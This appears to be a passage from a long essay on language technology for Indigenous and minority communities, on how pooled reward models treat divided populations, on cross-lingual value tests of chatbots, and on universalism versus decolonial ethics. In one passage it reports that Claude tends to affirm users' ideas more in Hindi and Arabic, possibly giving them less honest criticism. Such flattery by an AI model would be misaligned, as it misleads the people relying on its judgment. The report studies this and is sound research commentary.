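The alliance meant CARE to complement the FAIR principles, under which scientists make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The two can conflict, because a community cannot take back a dataset that anyone may reuse. Cooper and colleagues compared CARE with similar principles from Australia and New Zealand, and found a tension in all of them between keeping control of language data and taking part in developments that could help revive a language.

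Under the CARE principles, Whisper could benefit every Māori speaker and still fail on authority to control. A company that gives away the finished tool has met only part of the demand. But the principles do not settle which tools are worth building, since a translator and a private set of guided tours could both comply.

In New Zealand, the objection is mainly to outside control, and a company could meet much of it by asking permission first and accepting a refusal. In Kabulwarnamyo, giving the community control would not have been enough. *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios* (Bird, 2022) reports that people in Arnhem Land, the surrounding region, tend to connect language with identity, ancestors and land, and do not think of it as data. When they talk with Bird about learning, they mean learning by people, not machines.

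### Bird's proposal for contact languages

Bird bases a general policy on this contrast. About 500 of the world's languages are institutional, with a standard spelling, schooling and official uses. He proposes speech recognition and machine translation for these languages in all their regional varieties, including the contact languages that small communities use with outsiders. For the roughly 6,500 oral vernaculars, he wants developers to work with each community and start by asking what people there use language for.

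He illustrates the division of labour with an emergency message. A machine translates a warning from French into English. Speakers of Aboriginal English, who understand standard English well, pass it on in their own variety. Bilingual residents then explain it in the local languages. If someone in the community has to report a disaster, she will probably use the contact language too, so she needs a system that understands her kind of English.

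Bird also argues that literal translation can miss what people need. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Australian authorities told Aboriginal communities to wash their hands and "stand apart from each other", but many families lived in overcrowded houses where they could not do so. Elders of the Yolŋu, a people of Arnhem Land, objected that the authorities had bypassed them by choosing one person to carry the news. Bird suggests that "stay in your family groups" would have been better advice. This is a good argument for involving elders but a weaker one against translation software, because the original instruction would have been bad advice in English too.

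As evidence of low demand, he quotes the Canadian researcher Roland Kuhn, who wrote that of the Indigenous communities his team had spoken with, only the Inuit showed much interest in translation between their ancestral language and English or French. The others preferred tools for learning and using their languages. But most of the Indigenous participants Mager and colleagues questioned in the Americas thought translation would benefit their language, so Kuhn's finding may not apply outside Canada.

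Critics could object that this policy would deny useful tools to the people with the fewest alternatives. Some members of oral communities, often older people, do not speak the contact language well. Without such tools, a grandmother at a clinic would depend on a relative to interpret, even about matters she would rather keep from her family.

The first of Bird's two replies is that communities have bilingual members who already do this work and can explain an unfamiliar idea, where a machine would only replace the words. This is true of many communities, but relying on these interpreters leaves the grandmother's privacy unprotected and assumes they have the time.

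His second reply, that he does not want to confine any language to one category, is better. A local language may have speakers in distant cities, and institutions may develop it for schooling and literature, as they have Zulu and Haitian Creole, while it keeps its local functions. He also does not rule out technology for oral languages. In Arnhem Land, he sees openings for language-learning software and for a way to search untranscribed recordings. He proposes that a computer or a person pick out the important words in a recording for residents and learners to discuss, so that no one has to write out every sound.

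The estimate of 6,500 is therefore a starting assumption that a community can overturn by asking for something else. The dialect speakers of South Tyrol did this when they requested a speech recogniser, although nearly all of them can use standard German. Te Hiku fits the policy, because Māori is an official language with a written form and immersion schools.

The formula of Blasi and colleagues counts every language community as wanting every tool. Bird's view, used as a starting assumption, has the opposite weakness, because a funder who follows it might never ask an oral community whether it wants a translator.

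### Aboriginal English

Aboriginal English is a good test of the policy because about 80% of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people speak it and it is a contact variety of English, a well-served language. Many speakers say "aks" for "ask" or use double negatives. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues, 2025) describes a partnership between Google and the University of Western Australia to improve speech recognition for the variety.

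They list practical uses, such as dictating messages, captioning videos and getting through the automated phone lines of banks and government services. This supports Bird's view that contact languages are a sensible target. But they also write that research on what speakers need is scarce, and that some speakers may prefer to switch to standard English with a machine if it gets the job done faster. To show that the recogniser would be useful, they cite a study by Cooper and colleagues, who interviewed researchers, not a sample of speakers. The two papers share two authors. The case for the tool is plausible but not yet based on much evidence from the people who would use it.

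Aboriginal English is also more than a means of dealing with outsiders. Hutchinson and colleagues describe it as a strong marker of identity, and most of the ancestral languages are extinct or critically endangered. Some varieties of Aboriginal English are mostly unintelligible to speakers of standard English. There is no agreed spelling, and some writers deliberately use "Blak" for "Black". Word error rate would count "Blak" as a mistake, so the team plans to accept common variants and ask Aboriginal people how much exact transcription matters to them.

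The problem of control also arises with a contact language. In an earlier project, two of the researchers, Celeste Rodríguez Louro and Glenys Collard, recorded Aboriginal people "yarning", an Indigenous form of open-ended storytelling. Speakers talked about dispossession, trauma and suicide, and the researchers keep those recordings closed. They refused to use yarning for Google. Speakers instead respond to prompts from an Indigenous-owned company, and a team led by Collard, who is Nyungar, will erase sensitive material before anyone shares the recordings.

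An Indigenous advisory committee guides the project, and the research agreement includes a clause on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property. The clause commits the parties to work out how far Australian protocols should apply, but not to follow them. Google paid for the work and chose its goal. Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that this prevented Indigenous people from fully controlling the project's aims. They expect to make the recordings openly available in line with the FAIR and CARE principles, subject to the committee's advice. Indigenous people can decide what goes into the collection, but they will have little say over how others use it after its release.

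Te Hiku would probably reject this arrangement. But it gives Aboriginal participants far more influence than Māori had over Whisper, and the participants did not have to raise the money for a speech recogniser.

### One model for everyone or one community at a time

The main argument for large multilingual systems is cost. Te Hiku's funding had reached 15 million dollars by 2022, according to Mahelona's slides, and RNZ reports that the state agreed to support its language technology for seven years from 2020. At 15 million dollars per language, funding 6,500 languages would cost almost 100 billion dollars. This is an overestimate, because the money paid for more than a speech recogniser and later communities could reuse the software. But few peoples have a broadcaster with thirty years of recordings, or a government willing to pay.

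A single model spreads the cost over many languages. Meta's *No Language Left Behind* (2022) translated between about 200 languages. Its newest systems, Omnilingual ASR for speech recognition (2025) and Omnilingual MT for translation (2026), each cover more than 1,600. Meta paid local partners for some of the recordings behind Omnilingual ASR, and designed it so that a community can add a language with a few samples. This answers part of the older criticism, because speakers no longer have to wait for Meta to choose their language, but Meta still decided that the product would be a speech recogniser.

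Cooper and colleagues recommend starting with a community's needs, based on hour-long interviews with 17 researchers who work on language technology in or with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities. In the interviews, held between October 2022 and June 2023, all 17 said that a project must start this way and that recognising such needs takes long relationships. Several favoured "design for one, then scale", in which a team builds a tool with one community and turns the reusable part into a "digital shell", a template that other communities can fill and alter.

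In the process that Cooper and colleagues draw from this, researchers first ask a community about its goals, perhaps by demonstrating existing tools at a local event. They then approach its representative bodies and negotiate who will control the data and the results. They make data collection itself useful to participants, for example by teaching them about the technology. They store the recordings in a format that will last because, as one interviewee put it, "Apps and websites are disposable". They adapt the shell for other communities only after working with one or two.

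Most of the interviewees were not Indigenous, and none came from the Torres Strait. The team began with researchers it already knew of, who then suggested others, so agreement among them is unsurprising. The study is good evidence of what experienced researchers think has gone wrong in past projects, but it does not show that communities prefer this process or that it produces better tools. Cooper and colleagues offer the process for others to test, and say they have not resolved the conflict between serving one community and covering many languages.

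How easily another community can reuse a language technology depends on what is built into it. The Kabulwarnamyo recordings would be useless elsewhere, but another community could easily copy the method of walking a fixed route and replaying each explanation where it belongs. In 2023, Te Hiku was discussing sharing its technology with other Indigenous peoples. But its transcribers follow a single set of spelling guidelines, which speakers of Aboriginal English or Swiss German would have to replace or do without.

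Communities can also adapt a large model that someone else built. The South Tyrolean researchers adapted Whisper to local dialects at far less expense than starting from scratch. They could do this only because OpenAI had released the model openly, which was one of the things Te Hiku's team objected to. Leaving out the Māori audio to respect that objection would have made almost no difference to the South Tyroleans, since it made up about 0.2% of Whisper's training audio. But if a large share of the world's language communities refused to have their recordings used, there would be much less for anyone to adapt.

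## What does one reward model do when communities disagree?

Dialect speakers who adapt a speech recogniser can mostly agree on what somebody said in a recording. People agree much less about what a chatbot should say on religion, family or grief. Developers still tend to train a chatbot on the pooled choices of many people, and how they combine those choices affects whose preferred answer everybody gets.

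### From people's choices to a chatbot's answers

A developer shows raters pairs of answers to the same question and asks which is better. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that these judgments become the "human preferences" that guide training. A project manager or a client with power over the raters often decides which values come first.

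The developer then uses the choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score, *r*. The Bradley–Terry formula links the scores to the choices. It gives the probability that a rater picks answer *a* over answer *b*:

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

The probability that a rater picks one answer over the other depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give each answer an even chance, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

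In the last step, the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly. A chatbot that chased the score alone could drift into strange text that happens to please the reward model, so the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The chatbot's training objective is then to maximise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

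Here π stands for the probabilities with which the trained chatbot gives each possible answer *y*, and π₀ for those of the starting model. The first term is the average score of the chatbot's answers. The second measures how far its probabilities have moved from where they began, and β sets how much that movement costs. The best solution has a simple form. The odds of *a* over *b* are the starting odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the score gap and β:

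$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} \times e^{\,(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

### How a 70% majority becomes near-uniform behaviour

Suppose 70% of the raters come from a community that always prefers *a*, and 30% from one that always prefers *b*. The reward model has no information about who made each choice. It fits the data best when the formula puts the probability of choosing *a* at 70%, which requires a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

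If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, the trained chatbot's odds at β = 1 are 7 to 3, the same as the split among the raters. At β = 0.1, the exponent is ten times as large, so the odds become (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, and the second community almost never gets the answer it prefers. The table shows how often the chatbot answers *a* for majorities of different sizes.

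| Raters who prefer *a* | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |

The starting model matters too. If it favoured *b* by 99 to 1, the trained chatbot would still favour *b* by 42 to 1 at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 it would favour *a* by 48 to 1. These figures assume that training is carried out perfectly and to completion. Developers stop earlier and add other steps, so the calculation shows which way training pushes a chatbot but does not measure a real one.

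The 70% is also a share of the ratings, which may differ from a community's share of the world's population or of the chatbot's users. A community could make up most of the users but a minority of the raters.

A pooled score doesn't show whether a population is divided or undecided. If every rater found the two answers nearly equal and picked *a* seven times out of ten, the score gap would again be 0.85. Giving *a* almost every time would then do little harm, because everyone slightly prefers it. When the population is divided, the same behaviour gives 30% of people the answer they like less almost every time.

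### Rewards that depend on who is asking

A developer can avoid this by including each rater's community in the reward model's input. Raters within each community prefer the same answer, so the model learns to score *a* much higher for the first community and *b* much higher for the second. If the chatbot's input also includes the user's community, it learns to give each community its preferred answer. A single training objective, with a single reward model, can therefore produce different behaviour for different communities.

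Language is a poor guide to values, though it is the easiest label to use because every question is already written in a language. Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues (2022) note in *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* that culture varies greatly among people who share a language, and that the Nordic countries have a fairly similar culture despite speaking several languages.

Training a chatbot with the language label can leave some people worse off. Suppose that 70 of 100 raters write in language X, and 60 of them prefer *a*. The other 30 write in language Y, and 20 of them prefer *b*. Overall, 70 people prefer *a*, as before. At β = 0.1, a chatbot trained with the label favors *a* in X at odds of about 60 million to 1 and *b* in Y at about 1,000 to 1. Eighty people now nearly always get the answer they prefer, up from 70. The other 20 almost never do, including the ten who write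 in Y but prefer *a*, who were better off without the label.

Real populations are at least this mixed. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a Meta-led survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel plans. Three of the answers were selected to express different values, such as traditional, secular or balanced. In every country, substantial numbers of people leaned towards each of the four combinations of traditional or secular values with security or self-expression. So a chatbot that gave all Italian speakers the average Italian's answer would suit many Italians badly.

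### What pooling does when there are more than two answers

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's data, such as the rater's community, mood or instructions. They proved that with hidden context, the Bradley–Terry method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data in which raters compare every pair equally often.

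This is majority rule when there are two answers, but with more than two, the majority's favourite can lose. For example, suppose the 70% rank four answers *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, from best to worst, and the 30% rank them *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*.

| Answer | Preferred to *a* | Preferred to *b* | Preferred to *c* | Preferred to *d* | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | – | 70% | 70% | 70% | **70%** |
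| *b* | 30% | – | 100% | 100% | **77%** |
| *c* | 30% | 0% | – | 100% | **43%** |
| *d* | 30% | 0% | 0% | – | **10%** |

The reward model now gives *b* the highest score, although 70% of raters like *a* best. This may be a good compromise, since *b* is the majority's second choice and *a* is the minority's last. But *b* scores highest only because the developer included *c* and *d*, which nobody likes best, and without them *a* would score highest.

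Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 70% falsely ranked *b* last, its average would drop to 30% and *a* would win again, narrowly ahead of *c*, which would average 67%.

A choice also does not show how much it matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students with low incomes. The reward model learns to favor answers that leave the grant out. This slightly improves the answers for most users but badly harms the few who need the money.

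If students rated each answer on a common scale, the average could favour mentioning the grant. For example, if the information is worth −1 to the 80% of students with high incomes and 20 to the other 20%, the average is 3.2, and the chatbot should include it. Comparisons show which answer a student prefers, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many are collected. They also found that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if disagreement amounts to random noise of the same kind for every answer. Tired or careless raters might produce such noise, but disagreement between communities with different values does not fit this description.

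### Remedies and what they assume

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. A wide range is a sign that raters disagree. A developer can then train the chatbot on the low end of the range to avoid answers that some raters would score very badly.

The researchers tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. They removed the labels identifying which judgments were which, and the new model detected the mixture. It could explain 0.89 of the variation in the helpfulness data and 0.77 in the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 in the two combined.

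They also tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25% of cases. One version of the new model, using the low end of its range, did so in 13%, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This is good evidence that the method can find hidden disagreement, but that disagreement came from two sets of instructions, not two cultures. The method also does not identify who disagrees. It might leave every community with bland answers because it steers away from any that someone strongly dislikes.

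Another proposal is to train a separate reward model for each group and apply maximin, so that the chatbot does as well as possible for the group it serves worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r_g(y)\,]$$

Here *r*_g is the reward for group *g*. Say each community scores its favourite answer 1 and the other 0. A chatbot that gives *a* with probability *p* scores *p* with the first community and 1 − *p* with the second, so the lower score is highest when *p* is one half. The result would be the same if the communities supplied 99% and 1% of the raters. If there were a third answer that both scored 0.6, the chatbot would always give that one.

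Whether the worst-off group deserves this priority is a moral question, but applying the rule also requires the developer to know which groups exist and to have enough ratings from each. Treating a group as having one reward hides disagreement within it, just as the pooled model hid disagreement between groups.

The scores must also be comparable between communities, and the Bradley–Terry formula does not ensure that. It uses only the gaps between scores, so adding 5 to every score in the second community's reward model would change none of that model's predictions. But the second community would then appear to be doing very well whatever the chatbot said, and maximin would give *a* every time. Before maximin can protect either community, somebody has to decide which results are equally bad for both.

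Maximin matters most when the chatbot has to give everyone the same answer or cannot identify a user's community. If it can reliably distinguish the two communities, it can give each its favourite answer instead of a compromise.

All of these methods fail if raters never see the answer they would prefer. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, but if every option is secular, their choices cannot show this.

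Across 21 models, the usual method of drawing four answers at random from one model produced at least one answer with traditional values only 15% of the time. When the researchers asked a model for four answers "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%, so the models evidently could write these answers but seldom did by default. With answers generated this way, four standard training methods became much better at learning such preferences. A program based on GPT-4o classified the answers. It matched human labels 80% to 91% of the time, which is accurate enough to establish a difference this large.

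### Do models express the same values in every language?

The strongest models in recent tests mostly give the same answer to a yes-or-no question regardless of language. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested eight models on Swiss votes in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, and Claude on 93.8%. Llama did so on 58.3% and Mistral on 50.0%, and they were the only two models with statistically significant differences between languages.

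Mistral answered yes to 17% of the questions in German and 82% in Romansh. But it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions, so the 82% comes from about 28 answers. Counting refusals as no would lower the Romansh figure to about 48%.

Small open models also vary by language in a test based on Chinese values. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, wrote dilemmas based on news reports in the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper. In each dilemma, one option upholds one of twelve values, such as harmony, patriotism or the rule of law, and the other favours a short-term or personal gain. They tested four models in six languages. A small Mistral model's agreement with the options that uphold the values averaged 63.6 in Chinese and 91.4 in Russian. Qwen2.5-32B, a larger Chinese model, averaged between 87 and 92 in each of Chinese, English,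 Japanese and Russian. The twelve values match the Chinese state's official list of "core socialist values", so a high score shows agreement with that list, but not necessarily with most Chinese speakers.

Xu and colleagues also changed the models' choices without retraining them. They measured how a model's internal activity differed between the two kinds of option, then added that difference to its activity while it answered. Differences calculated from Chinese text increased support for the twelve values in the five other languages as well. A developer or a government could therefore use material in one language to promote the same values in many others.

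Average scores can hide differences on particular subjects. In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) asked more than thirty open models questions from the European Values Study, which professional survey teams had already translated into eight languages. They tested whether a model behaves like a polyglot with one set of opinions or like a crowd of people who each speak one language. The models fitted neither description, since each gave consistent answers across languages on some questions but not on others.

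*Claude's values across models and languages* (Anthropic, 2026) examines real conversations rather than survey questions. It covers 309,815 conversations with three recent versions of Claude, in the 20 languages people use most on Anthropic's site. After accounting for differences in what users asked for and the values they expressed, Anthropic found that Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it tended to affirm people's ideas, and most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic points out that two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might come away with different impressions of how good it is.

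Anthropic did not choose these differences between languages and does not yet know what causes them or how much of the variation is desirable. More warmth in Hindi could reflect how Hindi speakers like to talk, or it could mean that they get less honest criticism. The four scales in the study also capture only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that a Claude model assigned the labels, and that Anthropic could not fully rule out that the model labelled some languages differently.

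A model that is consistent across languages can still be closer to some communities' values than to others'. The Argument, an online magazine, reports that models tend to express liberal, secular values even in languages whose typical speakers do not share them. When models did give an opinion on whether people who dress or identify as the opposite sex should be treated like anyone else, they typically agreed strongly, compared with 12% of people in the World Values Survey.

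Zhang and colleagues found a similar lean in models' answers to everyday requests. In English, all 21 models gave answers that were almost entirely secular and favoured self-expression, which matched the preferences of only 41% of the people surveyed. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional answers.

### Does a question in someone's own language get an answer closer to their views?

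Early evidence suggested that asking a model questions in another language did not bring its answers closer to those of the language's speakers. Esin Durmus and colleagues found this in 2023 when they translated survey questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish for a version of Claude. A test of much newer models gives nearly the same result.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tests four models on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, in seven languages and covering 13 countries. It measures the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between a model's answer and the distribution of answers from people in the country. When the models answered in English with no mention of a country, this distance averaged between 0.31 and 0.37. The table shows how much of this distance was removed by each of four kinds of prompt, all in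 the local language. A negative number means the model moved further from local opinion.

| Model | Language only | User says "I am from" the country | Model answers as if from the country | Model predicts how someone from the country would answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
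| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing the language moved some answers towards local opinion and others away from it, so the average distance changed little. Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models. These models therefore contain some information about what people in a country think, but asking in the country's language is not enough to bring it out.

The knowledge is also patchy. Predictions improved most on religion and were poor on trust in institutions, where GPT-5.4 failed to predict China's unusually high level. The models did best for countries that differ sharply from the English-speaking world, such as Jordan and India, and gained little for Britain, Canada and the United States.

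Building a model for a language community does not guarantee that it will reflect the community's values. Jais, a model designed for Arabic, moved away from Arab respondents' answers when predicting them, while all four large models moved closer. Jais is much smaller than those models, so this does not show that a community gains nothing from having its own model.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, report the opposite result. They tested eight models on 144 questions from the same survey, covering ten countries. Switching the questions to a country's language brought the models' answers closer to its people's opinions in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-5's match with Chinese opinion rose from 0.835 to 0.860 when the questions were in Chinese, but its match with German opinion fell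 slightly, from 0.883 to 0.880, when they were in German.

The two teams gave the models different tasks, which may explain much of the conflict. Wedgwood and colleagues asked for one answer to each question. Liu and colleagues asked for a percentage for each option, such as 31% for the first and 4% for the second, and showed the models five examples. Asking a model for percentages is like asking it to predict a poll, and the language of the question is then a clue to which population was polled. If this is right, language helps a model guess what a population thinks but has little effect on the view it gives when asked for a single answer.

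Liu and colleagues also told the models in English to answer as someone from the country. On average over the eight models, this worked about as well as changing the language for China and Germany, and doing both worked better than either. GPT-5 gained more from the instruction than from the language. Its match with Chinese opinion rose to 0.895 when it answered in English as someone from China, and switching to Chinese as well raised it only to 0.898. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2025), which tested ten older models in 11 languages, found less benefit from changing the language. Asking for the perspective of a given nationality helped more, and doing both was no better than asking for that perspective in English. With every method tested, the models stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

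Predicting a community's values accurately also doesn't guarantee a good answer to one of its members. A chatbot could correctly predict that most Egyptians consider God important and still respond poorly to a particular Egyptian who asks about faith. Wedgwood and colleagues deliberately take no position on whether a chatbot should move towards its users' national average.

### How reliable are these tests?

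Small changes in wording and layout can change a model's answer, and researchers can easily mistake this for an effect of language. Labat and colleagues asked each question in 5,760 ways, combining every order of the five possible answers, letters or numbers as labels, three prompt endings, and eight languages. Only seven of the models were consistent enough for the full test. The most consistent, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, gave its most common answer 59% of the time, compared with about 20% for random guessing. When the researchers merged the five options into agree, neutral and disagree, the figure rose to 77%. A study that asks each question once in each language could therefore find differences that would disappear if the answers were reordered.

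In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions behind such surveys of models: that a model's closeness to a culture is a property of the model, not of the test's design; that closeness on a few issues predicts closeness on others; and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a culture. They concluded that survey-based tests have significant limitations and need systematic checks. Liu and colleagues did make some checks, and their rankings of countries barely changed when they shuffled the options.

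Translation causes further problems. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté noticed that the World Values Survey's question about "having casual sex" refers to frequently changing partners in the German version and to sex outside marriage in the Arabic version. A model with fixed values might reasonably answer the two versions differently. The human respondents also answered different questions, so some of the apparent distance between countries may come from translation.

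Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and may do so in a different language from the question. According to *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), most tests change both languages together or only the language of the question. These tests cannot show whether a different moral judgment comes from how the model understood the question or from how it reasoned afterwards.

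The distance measure in Wedgwood and colleagues' test can also mislead, because a large distance can mean that people within a country disagree with one another. If a country is split evenly on a yes-or-no question, any single answer leaves a distance of 0.5. Asking the model for percentages avoids this problem, but it tests how well the model can estimate a population's views, and users seldom ask a chatbot for percentages.

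These weaknesses most seriously weaken claims about small differences between languages. They cast less doubt on the finding that models lean towards secular and liberal answers, because this lean appears in both surveys and everyday requests, and in models from several countries.

Almost all of this evidence concerns large languages. The World Values Survey translates its questionnaire into any language that is the first language of at least 15% of a country's population, which leaves out nearly every Indigenous people. Romansh is the only language of its size in the survey-style tests, and the least consistent model refused to answer almost half the time in Romansh. For speakers of an oral vernacular such as Kunwinjku, there are no survey answers to compare with a chatbot's values.

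## Can any universal standard be defended?

Bird quotes two Indigenous scholars, Marie Battiste and James Youngblood Henderson, who want research to "value diversity over universality". He also quotes Article 3 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, under which these peoples freely decide their political status and pursue their own economic, social and cultural development. But the right in Article 3 is itself universal. The Declaration's preamble refers to the self-determination of "all peoples" (Australian Human Rights Commission copy, 2025). The Asia Pacific Forum, a network of human rights institutions, notes that the wording mirrors the first article of the two main human rights treaties of 1966. Anyone who says that each people should decide for itself is setting a rule for every government and company, including those that disagree.

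### Ends, limits and the right to decide

The critics can avoid this difficulty by objecting to only some universal principles. A universal end is a goal that everyone should pursue, such as a translator for every language. A universal limit forbids treating anyone in certain ways, whatever the goal, as when Schwartz asks researchers to do no harm. A universal rule about who decides, such as Article 3, gives someone a choice without specifying what they should choose.

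The decolonial critique mainly targets universal goals. Most of the assumptions Bird finds behind "language technology for all" concern what languages are like and what people should want from them. But he relies on universal limits when he objects to researchers taking data, and on a universal rule about who decides when he appeals to self-determination. Under that rule, he accepts that Indigenous people can choose to abandon their languages, an outcome few people in his field would welcome.

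These principles can conflict. A people might use its right to self-determination to keep girls out of school, which would break a limit that human rights lawyers apply to everyone. Under Article 34 of the Declaration, Indigenous peoples may keep their own institutions and customs in accordance with international human rights standards. Universal ends are also hard to avoid altogether. The natural reason to value self-determination is that people live better, or with more dignity, when they run their own affairs.

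### Why relativism cannot support the critique

Moral relativism is the view that moral standards bind only the people who hold them. It does not forbid one society to impose its values on another, though it can seem to, and so can seem to support the critics. The British philosopher Bernard Williams explained why in *Morality* (1972). The relativist claims that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", then concludes that it is wrong for one society to interfere with another. That conclusion uses "wrong" in a sense that applies to every society, which the first claim rules out. Williams added that the view had appealed to some liberal colonialists, including British administrators in West Africa.

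Relativism also excuses colonisers who met their own standards. Some of the officials who forbade Aboriginal children to speak their languages believed that English would do the children good. The ban was wrong by the families' standards, but a relativist has to say that only the officials' own standards applied to them, so they did nothing wrong.

A relativist could rightly reply that many colonisers broke their own rules. Colonial governments ruled people without their consent while politicians at home praised government by consent. But this reply works only against hypocrites. By that standard, a coloniser who openly said that some races had no right to consent would be less guilty than one who felt uneasy about denying it.

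A relativist could instead judge by her own standards, so that "colonisation was wrong" means "wrong by my standards". She can then condemn anyone. But if a company answers that taking the recordings was fine by its own standards, it hasn't contradicted her, and she has given it no reason to change. Te Hiku's team wanted more than this when they challenged OpenAI's right to build a model from Māori speech. They expected the question to matter to people who aren't Māori.

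Much of relativism's appeal comes from humility, but a person can be humble without being a relativist. An engineer can believe that there is a right answer about what a language community needs and that she is badly placed to know it, which gives her a reason to ask the community.

### A world in which many worlds fit

Mignolo and the Colombian anthropologist Arturo Escobar think that one universal standard and relativism are not the only options. They write about a pluriverse. In a passage on the P2P Foundation's *Pluriverse* page, Escobar describes it as made up of "mutually entangled and co-constituting but distinct worlds". A world in this sense is a way of living with its own knowledge and authorities. One example is the Quechua and Aymara idea of living well in harmony with the community and Mother Earth, which rules out treating nature as a stock of resources. The pluriverse's slogan,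 "a world in which many worlds fit", comes from the Zapatistas, an Indigenous movement in southern Mexico.

Dunford (2017), in *Toward a Decolonial Global Ethics*, finds two ideas in pluriversality. The first is that a value is pluriversal if it emerges from real dialogue between cultures, which a philosopher can't replace by imagining what others would say. The second is that the pluriverse is itself a value, and a way of living is legitimate only if other ways of living can survive beside it.

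Dunford thinks dialogue is not enough. People might agree on something that oppresses others, and dialogue alone could not show that they were wrong. He also worries that Mignolo's description of the decolonial view as one "option" among others could lead to accepting anything. He argues that the decolonial view has to be an imperative that every other option must respect.

This escapes relativism by adopting a universal limit. The limit is that nobody may live in a way that inevitably destroys other people's ways of living, and it applies even to a mining company that has never heard of the pluriverse. Dunford bases it on the equality of persons and peoples, which is as universal an idea as any in European philosophy. He argues that the principle differs from a colonial "global design" because it came out of exchanges among Indigenous, peasant and feminist movements and leaves many ways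 of living open. That is a good reason to trust it more than a principle one ministry wrote for everybody, but the principle is still universal.

Writers who skip this step have trouble objecting consistently to the imposition of values. *Coloniality and Decoloniality in the Global South Higher-Education Context* describes the Western standpoint as "as valid as any other" and identifies its imposition as the problem. But if every standpoint is equally valid, so is the standpoint of someone who believes in imposing their own.

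Olanipekun (2025), in *Relativism, Universalism and the Limits of the Pluriversal Model of Decolonization*, doubts that the pluriverse can escape relativism. An African or Asian model of knowledge would represent one group's outlook, just as the Western model does, and he thinks the pluriverse provides no standard for judging which is better. His argument is too quick, because an idea that comes from one place can still be true everywhere. It also applies more to Mignolo's "option" than to Dunford's imperative, which includes a standard. But he is right to ask how anyone would compare two worlds when the people in them want incompatible things.

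A ban on a language is an easy case of one world shutting another down, but in language technology it may be hard to tell when this is happening. Suppose that young speakers of an oral vernacular get an excellent assistant in English, use it every day and talk less with their elders. Thirty years later the vernacular is gone, although nobody forced them to give it up. This outcome is terrible if the worlds themselves are what matters, but there may be nothing wrong with it if what matters is people's freedom to live as they choose, provided that they also had a real chance to keep their language. The slogan about many worlds doesn't settle which of these views is right.

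### Human rights and capabilities

Human rights are mostly universal limits, and critics called them Western even before the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was adopted. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association warned the United Nations against a declaration that would express only the values of Western Europe and America. Dunford quotes Grosfoguel, who traces a line from forced Christian conversion to military intervention in the name of human rights.

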